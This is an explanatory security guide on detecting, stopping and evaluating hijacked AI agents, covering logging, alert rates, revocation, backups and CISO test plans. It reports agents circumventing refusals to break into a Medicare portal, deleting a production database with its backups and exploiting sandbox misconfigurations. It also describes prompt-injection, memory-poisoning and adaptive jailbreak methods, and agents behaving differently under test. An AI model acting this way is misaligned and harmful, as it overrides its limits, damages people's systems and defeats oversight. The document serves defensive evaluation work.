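Anthropic concludes from its own failures that custom components deserve the most suspicion. It reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and seccomp (a Linux filter on system calls) were dependable, while its own allowlist proxy failed. The start-up flaws in Claude Code fit the same pattern. A company's new proxy has not been through the years of skilled attacks that mature isolation software has survived.

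Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them. Still, the account covers a handful of failures at one company, which chose what to report. Anthropic's later review of its internal evaluations is consistent with that account. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

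The July findings complicate the lesson. Accomplish AI's researchers got root in Cowork's VM through a flaw in the Linux kernel, one of the most heavily examined programs in the world. Root in the VM gave them access to the rest of the Mac because of what Anthropic had chosen to share with the VM. At OpenAI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, an established commercial product called Artifactory. Artifactory was built to distribute packages, but OpenAI had in effect used it as a boundary between agents and the internet.

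A component's maturity is therefore evidence of its security only in the job it has long done under attack. A company should use established software for the sandbox and do most of its own testing on shared folders, proxies, start-up code and common services. It will still need some custom parts. When one of its custom proxies failed, Anthropic fixed the problem by writing another, because no standard list of approved domains could have distinguished a Cowork user's account from an attacker's.

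## Detection, shutdown and recovery

Permissions and isolation limit what a hijacked agent can do, but any harm they still allow continues until somebody notices and intervenes. That delay depends on the company's records and alerts. Less of the damage will last if staff can stop the agent and undo its work.

### A permitted call in the log

When the shop's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the log shows a successful, permitted call, just as it would for a reply about a late parcel. Someone can tell that the email is wrong only by comparing it with the agent's task. OpenAI lists the minimum records needed for this comparison, and the table applies them to the shop.

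| Record | The shop's case |
|---|---|
| **Person, agent and task** | The stranger who wrote, the email agent, and the message it was answering |
| **Context and policy** | A reference to the text the agent read, and the rules in force |
| **Action and destination** | One email, to the stranger's address |
| **Approvals and enforcement decisions** | No approval required; the gateway allowed the call |
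| **Result and material effect** | Email sent; one customer's address disclosed |

All of these records need a shared task identifier so that an investigator can connect them with each other and with the company's other security logs. Ordinary logs are weakest on the last row, the effect, because "success" means only that a call returned no error. A successful deletion may have removed one file or a whole archive. Recording the effect also lets responders distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from one that did damage.

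### Gateway, endpoint and harness records

No single component records all of this. A gateway record shows what the agent attempted and under what authority. An endpoint record, from the computer where the agent runs, shows the state of the agent and its surroundings at the time. A harness record can help explain why the agent acted and identify which credentials it used.

Suppose a coding agent reads a project description, runs a script it finds there, and the script uploads a password file. The harness records that the model read the description and then issued a command to run the script. The endpoint record shows the script opening the password file. The gateway records a request to an outside address and whether it allowed the request. An investigator with only the harness record would see a coding agent running a script, which is normal.

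Investigators can also trust some sources more than others. An attacker who takes over the harness may be able to falsify its records, while a gateway outside the agent's reach should still record what passed through it. The harness may also store the model's written reasoning, which is useful evidence but isn't always accurate. Clinton says Anthropic's staff used such text to work out why the incident-response agent had asked another agent for a code change.

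In July 2026, Clinton described the records that Claude Cowork can send to a company's security information and event management (SIEM) system, where staff collect and search logs. For each tool call, the records include the tool's name, its inputs, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the user and session. Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs or its Compliance API, a separate source of records for customers.

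Cowork's stream also includes the text of prompts by default, so employees' confidential material can end up in the SIEM. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and decision records while minimizing sensitive content. But an investigator may need the original text to find a hidden instruction. A company could store that text separately under tighter access and put only a reference to it in the log.

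### When the sandbox hides the agent

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on a company's computers and monitors them for suspicious programs and file access. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't see inside it. The VM used to contain the agent also kept the EDR out, so the whole VM showed up in the EDR as one opaque process.

Anthropic's remedy in May 2026 was an export that let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which the company conceded was "not the same as live monitoring". The stream Clinton described in July can deliver records sooner, but it still records activity at the level of tool calls. If the agent runs a script, the stream records one call, while EDR inside the VM could record each program the script starts.

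Installing EDR in the VM would restore that detail, but an attacker with root there might switch it off. Monitoring the VM from outside is more robust, because the host can observe network traffic and changes to shared folders. Anthropic's decision to move Cowork's agent loop to the host should also make the loop visible to EDR, but it weakens isolation. For code from untrusted sources, isolation is usually more valuable than visibility, because it works before anyone notices an attack. A company whose compliance rules require endpoint monitoring may be unable to put isolation first.

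### Why most alerts are false

Good records don't guarantee useful alerts. As an illustration, suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Checking one day's alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours. Staff with that workload will probably start to skim, and may dismiss the few real alerts along with the false ones.

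Judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode, the assumed detector doesn't seem unusually bad. Auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions. With the same invented mix of actions, it would block roughly 4,000 harmless ones to stop eight harmful ones. But a wrongly blocked command is less of a burden than an alert someone has to investigate, and the true share of harmful actions in an ordinary company may be very different.

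Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If a detector caught all 10 but still flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, only 1% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms or watching fewer actions raises that share much more. The last row of this table assumes that 2,000 of the million actions are high-impact, such as deletions and payments, and that these include eight of the 10 harmful ones.

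| What the detector watches | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All actions, 0.1% false-alarm rate** | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| **All actions, 0.01% false-alarm rate** | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| **High-impact actions only, 0.1% false-alarm rate** | 2 | 7.6 | 79% |

The narrow detector misses the two harmful actions outside its list, so it matters which actions are listed. In a commentary for SC Media, a vice president at the security vendor Cato Networks recommends an extra check whenever an agent deletes data, transfers money or changes access, even if the agent is fully authenticated and behaving normally. Those actions would also be a sensible starting list for alerts.

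Grouping alerts by task can also help. Suppose the million actions belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and all 10 harmful actions occur in one hijacked task. That task would produce nine or 10 alerts. If false alarms were independent, only one or two harmless tasks a day would produce three or more alerts. In practice false alarms cluster, because an unusual but legitimate task may trigger many of them.

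Decoy data gives a clearer signal, since no legitimate task needs it. The distinctive string that Anthropic's staff added to the Slack thread about the phishing exercise worked on this principle. A company could also plant false customer records and raise an alert whenever an agent opens one. If 200 of 200,000 records are decoys, an attacker who reads 1,500 at random has a 78% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰) of opening at least one. But an attacker who wants one particular customer's address will almost certainly open none of them. Routine jobs that read the whole database, such as backups, need an exemption.

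### How long breaches last

Clinton's figure of 67 days to contain an insider incident is an average from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations in 2025. The average had fallen from 81 days in 2024, but organizations contained only 13% of incidents in less than 30 days. DTEX, which sells insider-risk products, sponsored the research.

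Careless employees caused 53% of these incidents, malicious insiders 27% and credential thieves 20%. The average shows that organizations are often slow to contain people with valid access, but it doesn't predict how long a hijacked agent would go unnoticed, because these incidents are of a different kind. Clinton wants responses to agents in minutes, which seems right given their speed. An agent that took one action per second would take about 5.8 million actions in 67 days.

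Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives dates for a breach by an actual agent, reconstructed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

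| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
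| **15 September** | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review that began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the wait until September to "validating and investigating the facts". The government hadn't detected the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

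The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public reporting interface, without using a valid account or password. The case therefore provides evidence about detection time, but little about how long misuse of valid credentials would last. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

There was at least one warning sign. Albanese said the portal had refused the agent before the agent found a way around the blocks. A series of refusals followed by a success is a reasonable trigger for an alert, although public websites also refuse many requests from ordinary automated scanners.

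OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI also promised to notify affected organizations before it fully understands an incident. A company whose agents use outside services can decide in advance whom to contact about an incident, and check its inbox for such warnings more than once a day.

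### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Suppose an attacker has used text planted in an invoice to hijack an agent that prepares supplier payments. The agent has changed one supplier's bank details, queued three payments for 5 p.m. and started a sub-agent to update other suppliers' details. An alert reaches the security team at 4:30 p.m. The response has four steps.

1. **Stop the task.** The team ends the agent's run, so it makes no more tool calls. The sub-agent and the queued payments may continue.
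2. **Revoke the credentials.** The credential broker stops issuing tokens, and the team tells the affected services to reject those already in use. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept it until it expires unless they also receive notices of revocation.
3. **Contain downstream work.** The team stops the sub-agent, cancels the payments and blocks further use of the changed bank details.
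4. **Verify the effects.** The team compares the supplier records with an earlier copy and checks with the bank whether any money has left. The agent's own report isn't sufficient evidence.

Stopping the agent and revoking its token are separate steps because neither is enough alone. If the team only stops the agent, the sub-agent or a thief may keep using a valid token, which is why the bound on exposed records includes the token's remaining life. If the team only revokes the token, the agent can still work with data it has already read and with any service whose token the team overlooked. Payments the bank has already accepted would go out in either case.

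The most urgent step depends on the attack. If an attacker hijacks an agent, stopping the run usually ends most of the activity immediately. If an attacker steals a token, revoking the token comes first, because the attacker's program runs on a machine the company doesn't control.

Responders also have to decide how much to shut down. Cowork gives each session a token. Anthropic says the company can revoke it without affecting the user's own access, so the employee can keep working. Clinton describes broader options: blocking write operations on one connector, removing access from a group of users, and disabling all connectors for the whole organization, including in active sessions. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority to preserve useful work. That advice assumes responders know which authority the attacker used. If they don't, it may be safer to shut down widely for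 a short time and then restore access in stages.

### The risks of automatic shutdown

Software can stop an agent within seconds, while an on-call employee may need many minutes. But if the detector in the first row of the alert table were allowed to shut agents down automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless actions a day.

If *p* is the share of alerts that are real, *H* is the harm that a justified stop prevents, and *C* is the cost of a mistaken one, automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average when

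*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

To justify an automatic stop, *H* has to be about 105 times *C* when *p* is 0.9%, but only about a quarter of *C* when *p* is 79%, as with the narrow detector. An automatic stop therefore makes more sense for a large payment than for an unusual database query.

Shutdowns carry risks besides false alarms. An attacker who knows what triggers a shutdown could halt the company's work by planting text that makes agents attempt a forbidden action. A shutdown can also leave a transaction half finished. If an agent has issued a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, restarting it may pay the customer twice. If the sandbox deletes its files when a session ends, stopping the agent may also destroy evidence unless the system copies the files first.

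OpenAI limits automated response to pre-approved containment actions with clear bounds and leaves judgment over serious or ambiguous incidents to people. For example, software could pause one task or block one destination on its own, while a person decides whether to disable every agent in the company. Agents can help responders reconstruct events, but these agents need protection too, because the records they read may contain the text that caused the breach. Anthropic warns that investigation tools are also open to attack.

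### Backups and reversible actions

Some harm happens too fast for any response. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and all volume-level backups (copies of the storage the database ran on) with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider.

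Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane and Railway both say the data has since been recovered. Crane blames Railway and the AI industry as well as the agent, and he isn't a neutral witness because he is the injured customer. He also says the agent "confessed in writing", but a model's later explanation doesn't establish why it acted.

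The Tom's Hardware article *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's system wiped the backups once the main database was gone. Nobody can investigate an alert in nine seconds, so only a limit on deletion or a surviving copy would have helped. A company therefore has to keep control over backups in a separate domain that the agent can't enter, and check that deleting the original doesn't automatically delete the copies.

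Backups also have to go back far enough. An agent that quietly alters records may do so for weeks, and each new backup will include the altered data. If the company keeps backups for 30 days but discovers the changes after 54 days (the time OpenAI took to document the Medicare breach), it has no clean backup left. Keeping a few monthly backups for longer would solve this, though the company would lose or have to re-enter legitimate changes made since the last clean one.

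Reversible actions can make restoring a backup unnecessary. For example, a database can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, and a payment service can hold a transfer for an hour. The delay must be longer than detection is likely to take, and the agent must not be able to shorten it or erase the hidden records. Some actions cannot be made reversible, so Clinton recommends human review for destructive or "one-way" decisions by agents that use information from untrusted sources. For an agent that handles email and reads web search results, he suggests letting it write drafts but not send them outside the company.

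### Memory that reloads

Hostile text in an agent's memory can hijack the agent again at the next start, so the memory has to be clean before operators restore the agent's access. They can check the places where Anthropic says an injection can persist: product memory, project instruction files, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents.

Searching the agent's memory for the hostile text may not be enough, because the agent may have saved a summary of it in different words. Responders can do better by restoring the memory to its state before the agent first read the text, then reviewing every later entry before putting it back. This requires earlier copies of the memory and a log of who or what wrote each entry. Without them, the company may have to erase the entire memory, including useful information such as customers' preferences.

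Responders also need to remove the source of the hostile text, such as an email still in the mailbox, and check other agents that read the same material or shared the same memory. Anthropic expects classifiers that screen memory at start-up to become more common. They can catch some hostile text that a manual review misses, but they can miss some too. After the clean-up, the company can restart the agent with read-only access and watch whether it tries the same action again before restoring write access.

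## What a CISO's evaluation must check

Before an agent gets access to a company's live systems, the chief information security officer (CISO) usually has to decide whether the controls around it are good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published checklists for this decision. The checklists are a sensible place to start, but a CISO also needs evidence that the controls work and a measure of the harm they fail to prevent.

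### Two published checklists

In July 2026, Clinton set out four questions that Anthropic's reviewers ask about a proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?
4. What can the security team observe?

A CISO should also check seven requirements for the environment around the agent. The company's own login system should issue and revoke the agent's identity. Administrators should approve each connector and be able to remove single actions within it. The sandbox should hold no production credentials, and all its outbound traffic should pass through a proxy it can't bypass. Records should reach the company's SIEM, and one switch should disable connectors for everyone.

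In August, OpenAI published seven first actions for CISOs: keeping an inventory of agents, ranking them by potential impact, setting conditions for giving an agent more reach, limiting its authority to the task, testing the safeguards under realistic conditions, reassessing after meaningful changes, and preparing to intervene.

Clinton's requirements are mostly features that a product has or lacks, so a buyer can ask a vendor about them, while OpenAI's are mostly work the buyer must do itself. Both Clinton and OpenAI want the CISO to know what an agent can reach, whose authority it uses, how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether staff can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

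Neither checklist includes thresholds. A CISO who follows both still has to decide how many attacks to try, how many exposed records are too many, how quickly staff must stop the agent, and how much of its work the agent must still complete.

An agent that takes in no untrusted content has little risk of prompt injection, but it can still exceed its task unprompted. Clinton's statement that such an agent's agent-specific risk is "near zero" and that the company should move quickly needs that qualification. Files were also stolen from Cowork through Anthropic's own approved domain, which is a counterexample to his claim that when a proxy allows only chosen domains, "there is nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything."

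### Documented, configured, held under test

Evidence for a control comes in three grades. The control is documented if someone has written down that it exists. It is configured if someone has confirmed it is switched on in the system the agent will use. It has held under test if a tester tried to get past it in that system and failed.

For a limit on how many customer records an agent may read per minute, the first grade of evidence is a vendor's web page that describes the limit. The second is an export of the company's own settings, showing a limit of 50 records a minute. The third is a log of a test in which a tester requested records as fast as possible and the database refused everything above 50 a minute.

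A control can meet one grade and fail the next. In the outside tests where Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the block on internet access was documented but not configured. Cowork's allowlist was configured correctly but failed when researchers tested it.

Most evidence that buyers see is of the first grade. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and public agents. Its researchers found that 83% of the defences claimed for these agents had no independent verification. Isolation, which greatly affects the blast radius, was among the hardest defences to verify. An unverified defence may still work, and because the scoring rewards openness, a vendor that keeps a good control confidential scores lower than it should.

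The same assessment found that 37% of the agents had good logs but weak controls for preventing harm. For another 38%, an irreversible action could finish before any monitoring was likely to react. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) distinguishes knowing what an agent is allowed to do from being able to prove what it did. A CISO needs both, plus proof of what the agent can't do.

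A period without incidents is weak evidence that an agent's controls work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how an attacker inserted an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension in July 2025. Amazon concluded that the malicious code never ran because it contained a syntax error. A customer who looked only at the outcome would have seen no damage, even though no control had stopped the attack.

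A certificate does not show whether a group of agents stays contained. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) describes a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001. According to the briefing, both cover risk committees and documentation but not technical checks, such as containment tests for groups of agents. The consortium has its own framework, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the others. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the briefing, says no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates under frameworks with and without such checks.

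### Ten claims and how to test them

The table restates the controls as claims that a company or vendor might make about an agent. The tests should run in a copy of the production system with invented data, or in production with marked test records.

| Claim | Test | Evidence that would pass it | Common false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every agent is on the register and has an owner** | Compare the register with running programs, issued tokens and connector logs | Every agent found is on the register, with a named owner | Procurement has a list of the agents it bought |
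| **We know what the agent can reach** | From inside its environment, try to contact every system, account and other agent | The connections that succeed match the documented list | The agent has only a few tools |
| **Its tools are safe in combination** | Try to move marked data from each sensitive source to each way out | No marked data arrives outside | Each tool passed its own review |
| **Something outside the agent limits each serious action** | Send the forbidden payment, deletion or export with the agent's own credentials | The affected system refuses and records the attempt | The agent refused when a tester asked it to misbehave |
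| **Credentials are narrow and short-lived** | Copy a token and use it on another machine, for another task and after it expires | All three uses fail | The product supports OAuth |
| **Approved destinations allow only what the agent needs** | At each one, try uploads, posts and an outsider's account | The proxy or service blocks every function the agent doesn't need | Traffic goes only to trusted domains |
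| **Staff can revoke access** | Revoke it during a task, then keep using the old tokens at every service | The last successful request falls within the agreed time | The console lists the agent as stopped |
| **The logs show what happened** | Give the records to an investigator who didn't see the test | The investigator names the task, its source, each action and its effect | The dashboard shows plenty of events |
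| **The company can recover** | Delete and alter test data as the agent, then restore everything | Clean data and memory return in the agreed time, and the agent's identity can't touch the backups | Last night's backup finished without errors |
| **The company and its provider know who does what** | Rehearse an incident that needs the provider's help | The provider supplies the records and stops the access in the agreed time | The provider has a security certificate |

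The first claim is harder to support than it sounds. Help Net Security reports that, in the AIUC-1 briefing, only 21% of executives said they had complete visibility of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. Purchase records are a poor source for the register. The head of the AI Risk Quadrant project told Help Net Security that employees usually adopt coding agents and agents that operate a computer without going through procurement, and that these agents have the weakest defences and the largest blast radii. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running. This comparison will still miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal account, which may be visible only in the company's outbound traffic.

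Testing combinations is manageable if the tester pairs each sensitive source with each way to send data out, instead of trying every pair of tools. An agent with six sensitive sources and four ways to send data out needs 24 tests. AI Risk Quadrant found all three parts of the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents it scored, so a CISO should expect to find at least one working path before controls are applied.

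The tests have to use the real harness and its stored memory. Matsuoka points out that an agent can carry a hidden rule that takes effect only under certain conditions, such as when a particular tool or memory record is present. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently inside the company's own agent. The evaluator should copy the memory, plugins and settings into the test system and replace any personal data with invented data.

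Recovery has to cover the same components. In May 2026, according to Matsuoka, malware in about 323 packages on npm, a public software library, added a start-up command to Claude Code's settings. The command stole credentials again each time a session began. If a company had restored its files and replaced the model but kept those settings, the command would have continued to steal credentials.

### What the provider has to show

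How the company and the provider divide security duties depends on who runs the agent. If the company runs it and buys only the model's answers, OpenAI makes the company responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls. If a provider runs the whole platform, the provider secures the service and keeps customers separated from each other. The company still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach and when it needs approval. If the platform stores credentials, the provider has to protect them and the company has to limit what those credentials allow.

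This division determines what a company can test for itself. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's research agent. They hid instructions in an email, and the agent collected private data from the inbox and sent it to them in a web address. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so, as Matsuoka notes, it might leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's endpoint records. Even a customer with excellent monitoring would have needed the provider's records to investigate. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

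Clinton advises CISOs to ask vendors which requirements they can show working in the customer's own systems today. A demonstration is better evidence than a document, but if it shows only normal use, it reaches only the second grade. The CISO should also choose a forbidden action and check that the control blocks it. If the vendor doesn't allow such tests, the CISO can accept a recent report from an independent tester, provided it covers the same product, version and settings. Without a test or such a report, the CISO should treat the control as documented only and estimate the blast radius as if the control were absent.

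### The assumed-breach test

Most security tests of agents begin with an attempt to fool the model. OpenAI, for example, recommends planting malicious instructions in the content an agent retrieves. If the model ignores those instructions, the tester learns little about the controls meant to contain a compromised agent, because the agent never attempts an action they should block.

In an assumed-breach test, the tester writes the tool calls in place of the compromised agent's model and tries to cause a named harm. The tester has all of the agent's legitimate access, including its credentials, tools, memory and network. The result is the effect the tester completed and how long it took to stop it.

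The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have warned that agents may behave differently during tests. The method also avoids this problem because the tester chooses the actions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes a test.

The customer-support agent with 200,000 records in reach is a useful case. Suppose the company has accepted the calculated bound of 1,500 exposed records, or 30 minutes at 50 a minute. The test could run as follows:

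1. The CISO names the harm, which is exposing records to someone who shouldn't see them, and sets 1,500 as the limit.
2. Engineers copy the production system and fill the database with invented customers.
3. The tester takes control of the agent's tool calls. The staff who respond to alerts know that tests happen but don't know when.
4. The tester tries several routes to the harm, and engineers reset the system after each one.
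5. An observer notes the times of the first harmful action, the first alert, the stop command and the last request that succeeded.
6. The observer counts the exposed records in the database's own log, not in the agent's report.

The results in this table are invented, but they show what such a test can find.

| Route | Records exposed | Time until access ended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
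| **Read at the permitted speed** | 1,650 | 33 minutes | The alert and the stop command came three minutes later than planned |
| **Run ten copies of the agent** | 12,000 | 24 minutes | The limit applied to each copy separately |
| **Read five records a minute** | 2,400 | Still open after eight hours | No alert fired |
| **Put data in the address of an image in a draft** | 1 for each draft opened | Still open after eight hours | The employee's email program loaded the image before anyone approved the email |
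| **Send an email without approval** | 0 | Refused at once | Nothing |

The approval rule held, so the agent would have passed a test limited to sending unapproved emails. Three of the other four routes exceeded the calculated bound. The first overrun is small, and the company might fix it with faster alerts. The second is eight times the accepted figure and needs a single database limit shared by all copies. The slow route needs a cap on the total. The draft route exposes only a few records, and the company can close it by blocking remote images.

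It would be simpler to have the database release only the record of the customer who wrote in. The tester would then repeat every route and also try sending a message that appears to come from another customer. The stricter limit depends on identifying the sender correctly, so forging the sender might now be the easiest attack.

An assumed-breach test covers only the routes someone tries. A second tester who didn't design the system may think of others, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews. The test also doesn't measure how often an attacker would gain control in the first place; measuring that requires repeated trials of the model.

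### What a run of clean trials can prove

Suppose a tester sends an agent 100 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3%. Higher rates would make the result even less likely, so the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3%. Any rate below that remains plausible.

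For *n* clean trials, the bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3 divided by *n* once *n* is more than about 30.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 26% | 2,600 |
| **100** | 3% | 300 |
| **300** | 1% | 100 |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | 10 |

A vendor who reports no failures in ten attempts has shown very little. Even one failure in 100 attempts weakens a result considerably, raising the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to about 4.7%.

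The formula requires independent trials that resemble the attacks the agent will face, and an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Most failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, although the failure rates originally reported for many of them were near zero.

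In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7, the attack success rate rose from about 0.1% for one attack to 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts. At 0.1%, a tester who made 100 single attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing none succeed, and might conclude that the agent was safe from a persistent attacker.

Counting a whole campaign as one trial is better than counting each attempt separately. In a campaign, the tester picks a goal and gives a skilled attacker or an attacking program up to 100 attempts to reach it. To show with 95% confidence that such campaigns succeed at most 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 in a row without a success, or up to 5,900 attempts. This bound covers only attackers about as skilled as the tester, and campaigns that all use the same method aren't fully independent.

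A low failure rate can also hide a concentrated risk. Matsuoka warns that agents with the same model, extensions or memory can fail together. If a company runs 500 copies of one agent with a 1% failure rate, more than five could fail at once.

The number of trials matters less for controls written in ordinary code. A database that refuses the 51st request in a minute will normally do so every time, so repeating the same test 3,000 times would add little. The tester should instead try different routes, such as parallel copies of the agent, other tools and requests sent directly to the database. A company can learn more about such controls from a few dozen varied tests than about a model from thousands of attacks, which is another reason to prefer these controls for the worst harms.

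### Legitimate work completed

An agent that refuses every request would pass all the tests so far. The evaluation must therefore also measure useful work, using the same settings as the security tests. Otherwise, a vendor could show strong security with strict settings and good performance with loose ones.

The company can replay ordinary past cases with the controls on and off. Suppose the support agent correctly handles 180 of 200 old messages (90%) without the controls and 164 (82%) with them. The evaluator should read the 16 lost cases to find which control caused each loss. If 12 failed because the agent couldn't see a customer's earlier refund, the company could add a tool that returns only the refund history.

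Published completion rates are a poor substitute for testing with the company's own tasks and model. CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, as Matsuoka reports, but only 24.9% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The company's own rate could be higher or lower than both.

The evaluation should also measure how employees behave, since obstructive controls can drive them to other tools. During a trial, the company can count how often employees ask for exceptions, abandon a task or finish it in another product.

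### When to repeat the evaluation

Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how an evaluation can become outdated. Clinton describes the initial answers to the four questions. The agent took in no untrusted content, because it read only the company's own logs and internal Slack. It could write only new documents and Slack messages. The worst outcome Anthropic's staff could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted incident channel. The SIEM recorded all the agent's actions.

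The agent began asking another agent for code fixes after a model upgrade, with no other change. Anthropic's staff then revised their assessment of the worst outcome to a code change containing a line from the production logs.

Clinton is right that the controls worked, since a person still reviewed the code before it went live. But that review was part of the other agent's process, and the original assessment of the incident-response agent doesn't appear to have relied on it. If the other agent could have released code without review, the same Slack message could have changed a production system.

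The route also existed before the upgrade. The old model could have sent the same message but never did. An evaluator who asked what the model was likely to do would have missed the route. An assumed-breach tester with the agent's Slack access could have found it in the first evaluation by asking every other agent in Slack for help.

Published guidance differs on whether a new model calls for a new review. OpenAI tells companies to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, but doesn't list model upgrades. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include model changes among the conditions to evaluate. Matsuoka goes furthest and would treat any change to the model, prompts, harness, plugins, tool descriptions, policy or approved memory as a new security release.

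Matching the tests to the change is more practical than repeating the whole evaluation after every small change. Full repeats would be expensive, and staff would soon start to avoid them.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| **New model version** | Injection campaigns, legitimate tasks, and a search for new routes |
| **New or altered tool, including its description** | Tests of tool combinations and approved destinations |
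| **Wider data access or permissions** | Tests of reach, and the assumed-breach test |
| **Fewer approvals or longer unattended runs** | The assumed-breach test, because the agent can now complete more before anyone decides |
| **New powers for another agent that accepts its messages** | Tests of reach |
| **An incident or a near miss** | The test of the control involved, and of similar controls elsewhere |

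The company needs a way to notice when a tool or model changes so that it can respond. Anthropic points out that a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time after approval, whereas a company can pin the version of a tool it installs locally. A hosted model can also change after approval, so the buyer should ask for notice of upgrades and continued access to the old version while it runs its tests. If the provider can't offer either, the company should run a small set of tests every day and investigate when the results change.

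A fixed expiry date catches changes that nobody noticed. Clinton writes that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't keep up with systems that change faster, and he advises planning for the model the company will have in six months. For the incident-response agent, following that advice would have meant assuming from the start that the agent would use any route open to it.

### Approve, narrow or refuse

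The evidence should lead to one of three decisions.

The CISO should approve the agent if harm in the assumed-breach test stayed within the accepted limit on every route, the control on each serious action worked when tested, staff stopped the agent within the agreed time, and the agent still completed enough legitimate work.

**Approval with a narrower reach** is right for an agent that failed one of these tests but would pass with less data, fewer tools or more approval steps. The approval should take effect only after the narrower version has passed. In the invented results, the company would approve the support agent on these terms once the database released only the writer's record and the tester had tried every route again.

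A CISO should refuse to approve an agent if it could cause unacceptable harm before anyone could intervene and no narrower version of it would be useful. The CISO should also refuse if the company can't stop the agent, or if the agent's safety depends on a control for which the provider's only evidence is documentation.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would reject more deployments than these rules do, because they advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can read 200,000 customer records hardly qualifies, however well it does in the tests, though one that sees only the current customer's order status might. A company that uses agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks than the agencies advise should record why it thinks the benefit justifies the risk.

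Refusing an agent also carries risks. Clinton argues that it drives employees to use agents in secret, leaving the company with no records and generally no way to shut the agents off. His employer benefits when companies approve agents, but the AI Risk Quadrant's findings about agents that bypass procurement support the concern. A CISO who refuses an agent should therefore offer an approved way to do the same work and watch for unapproved tools, but shouldn't approve an agent that failed the evaluation just to prevent secret use.

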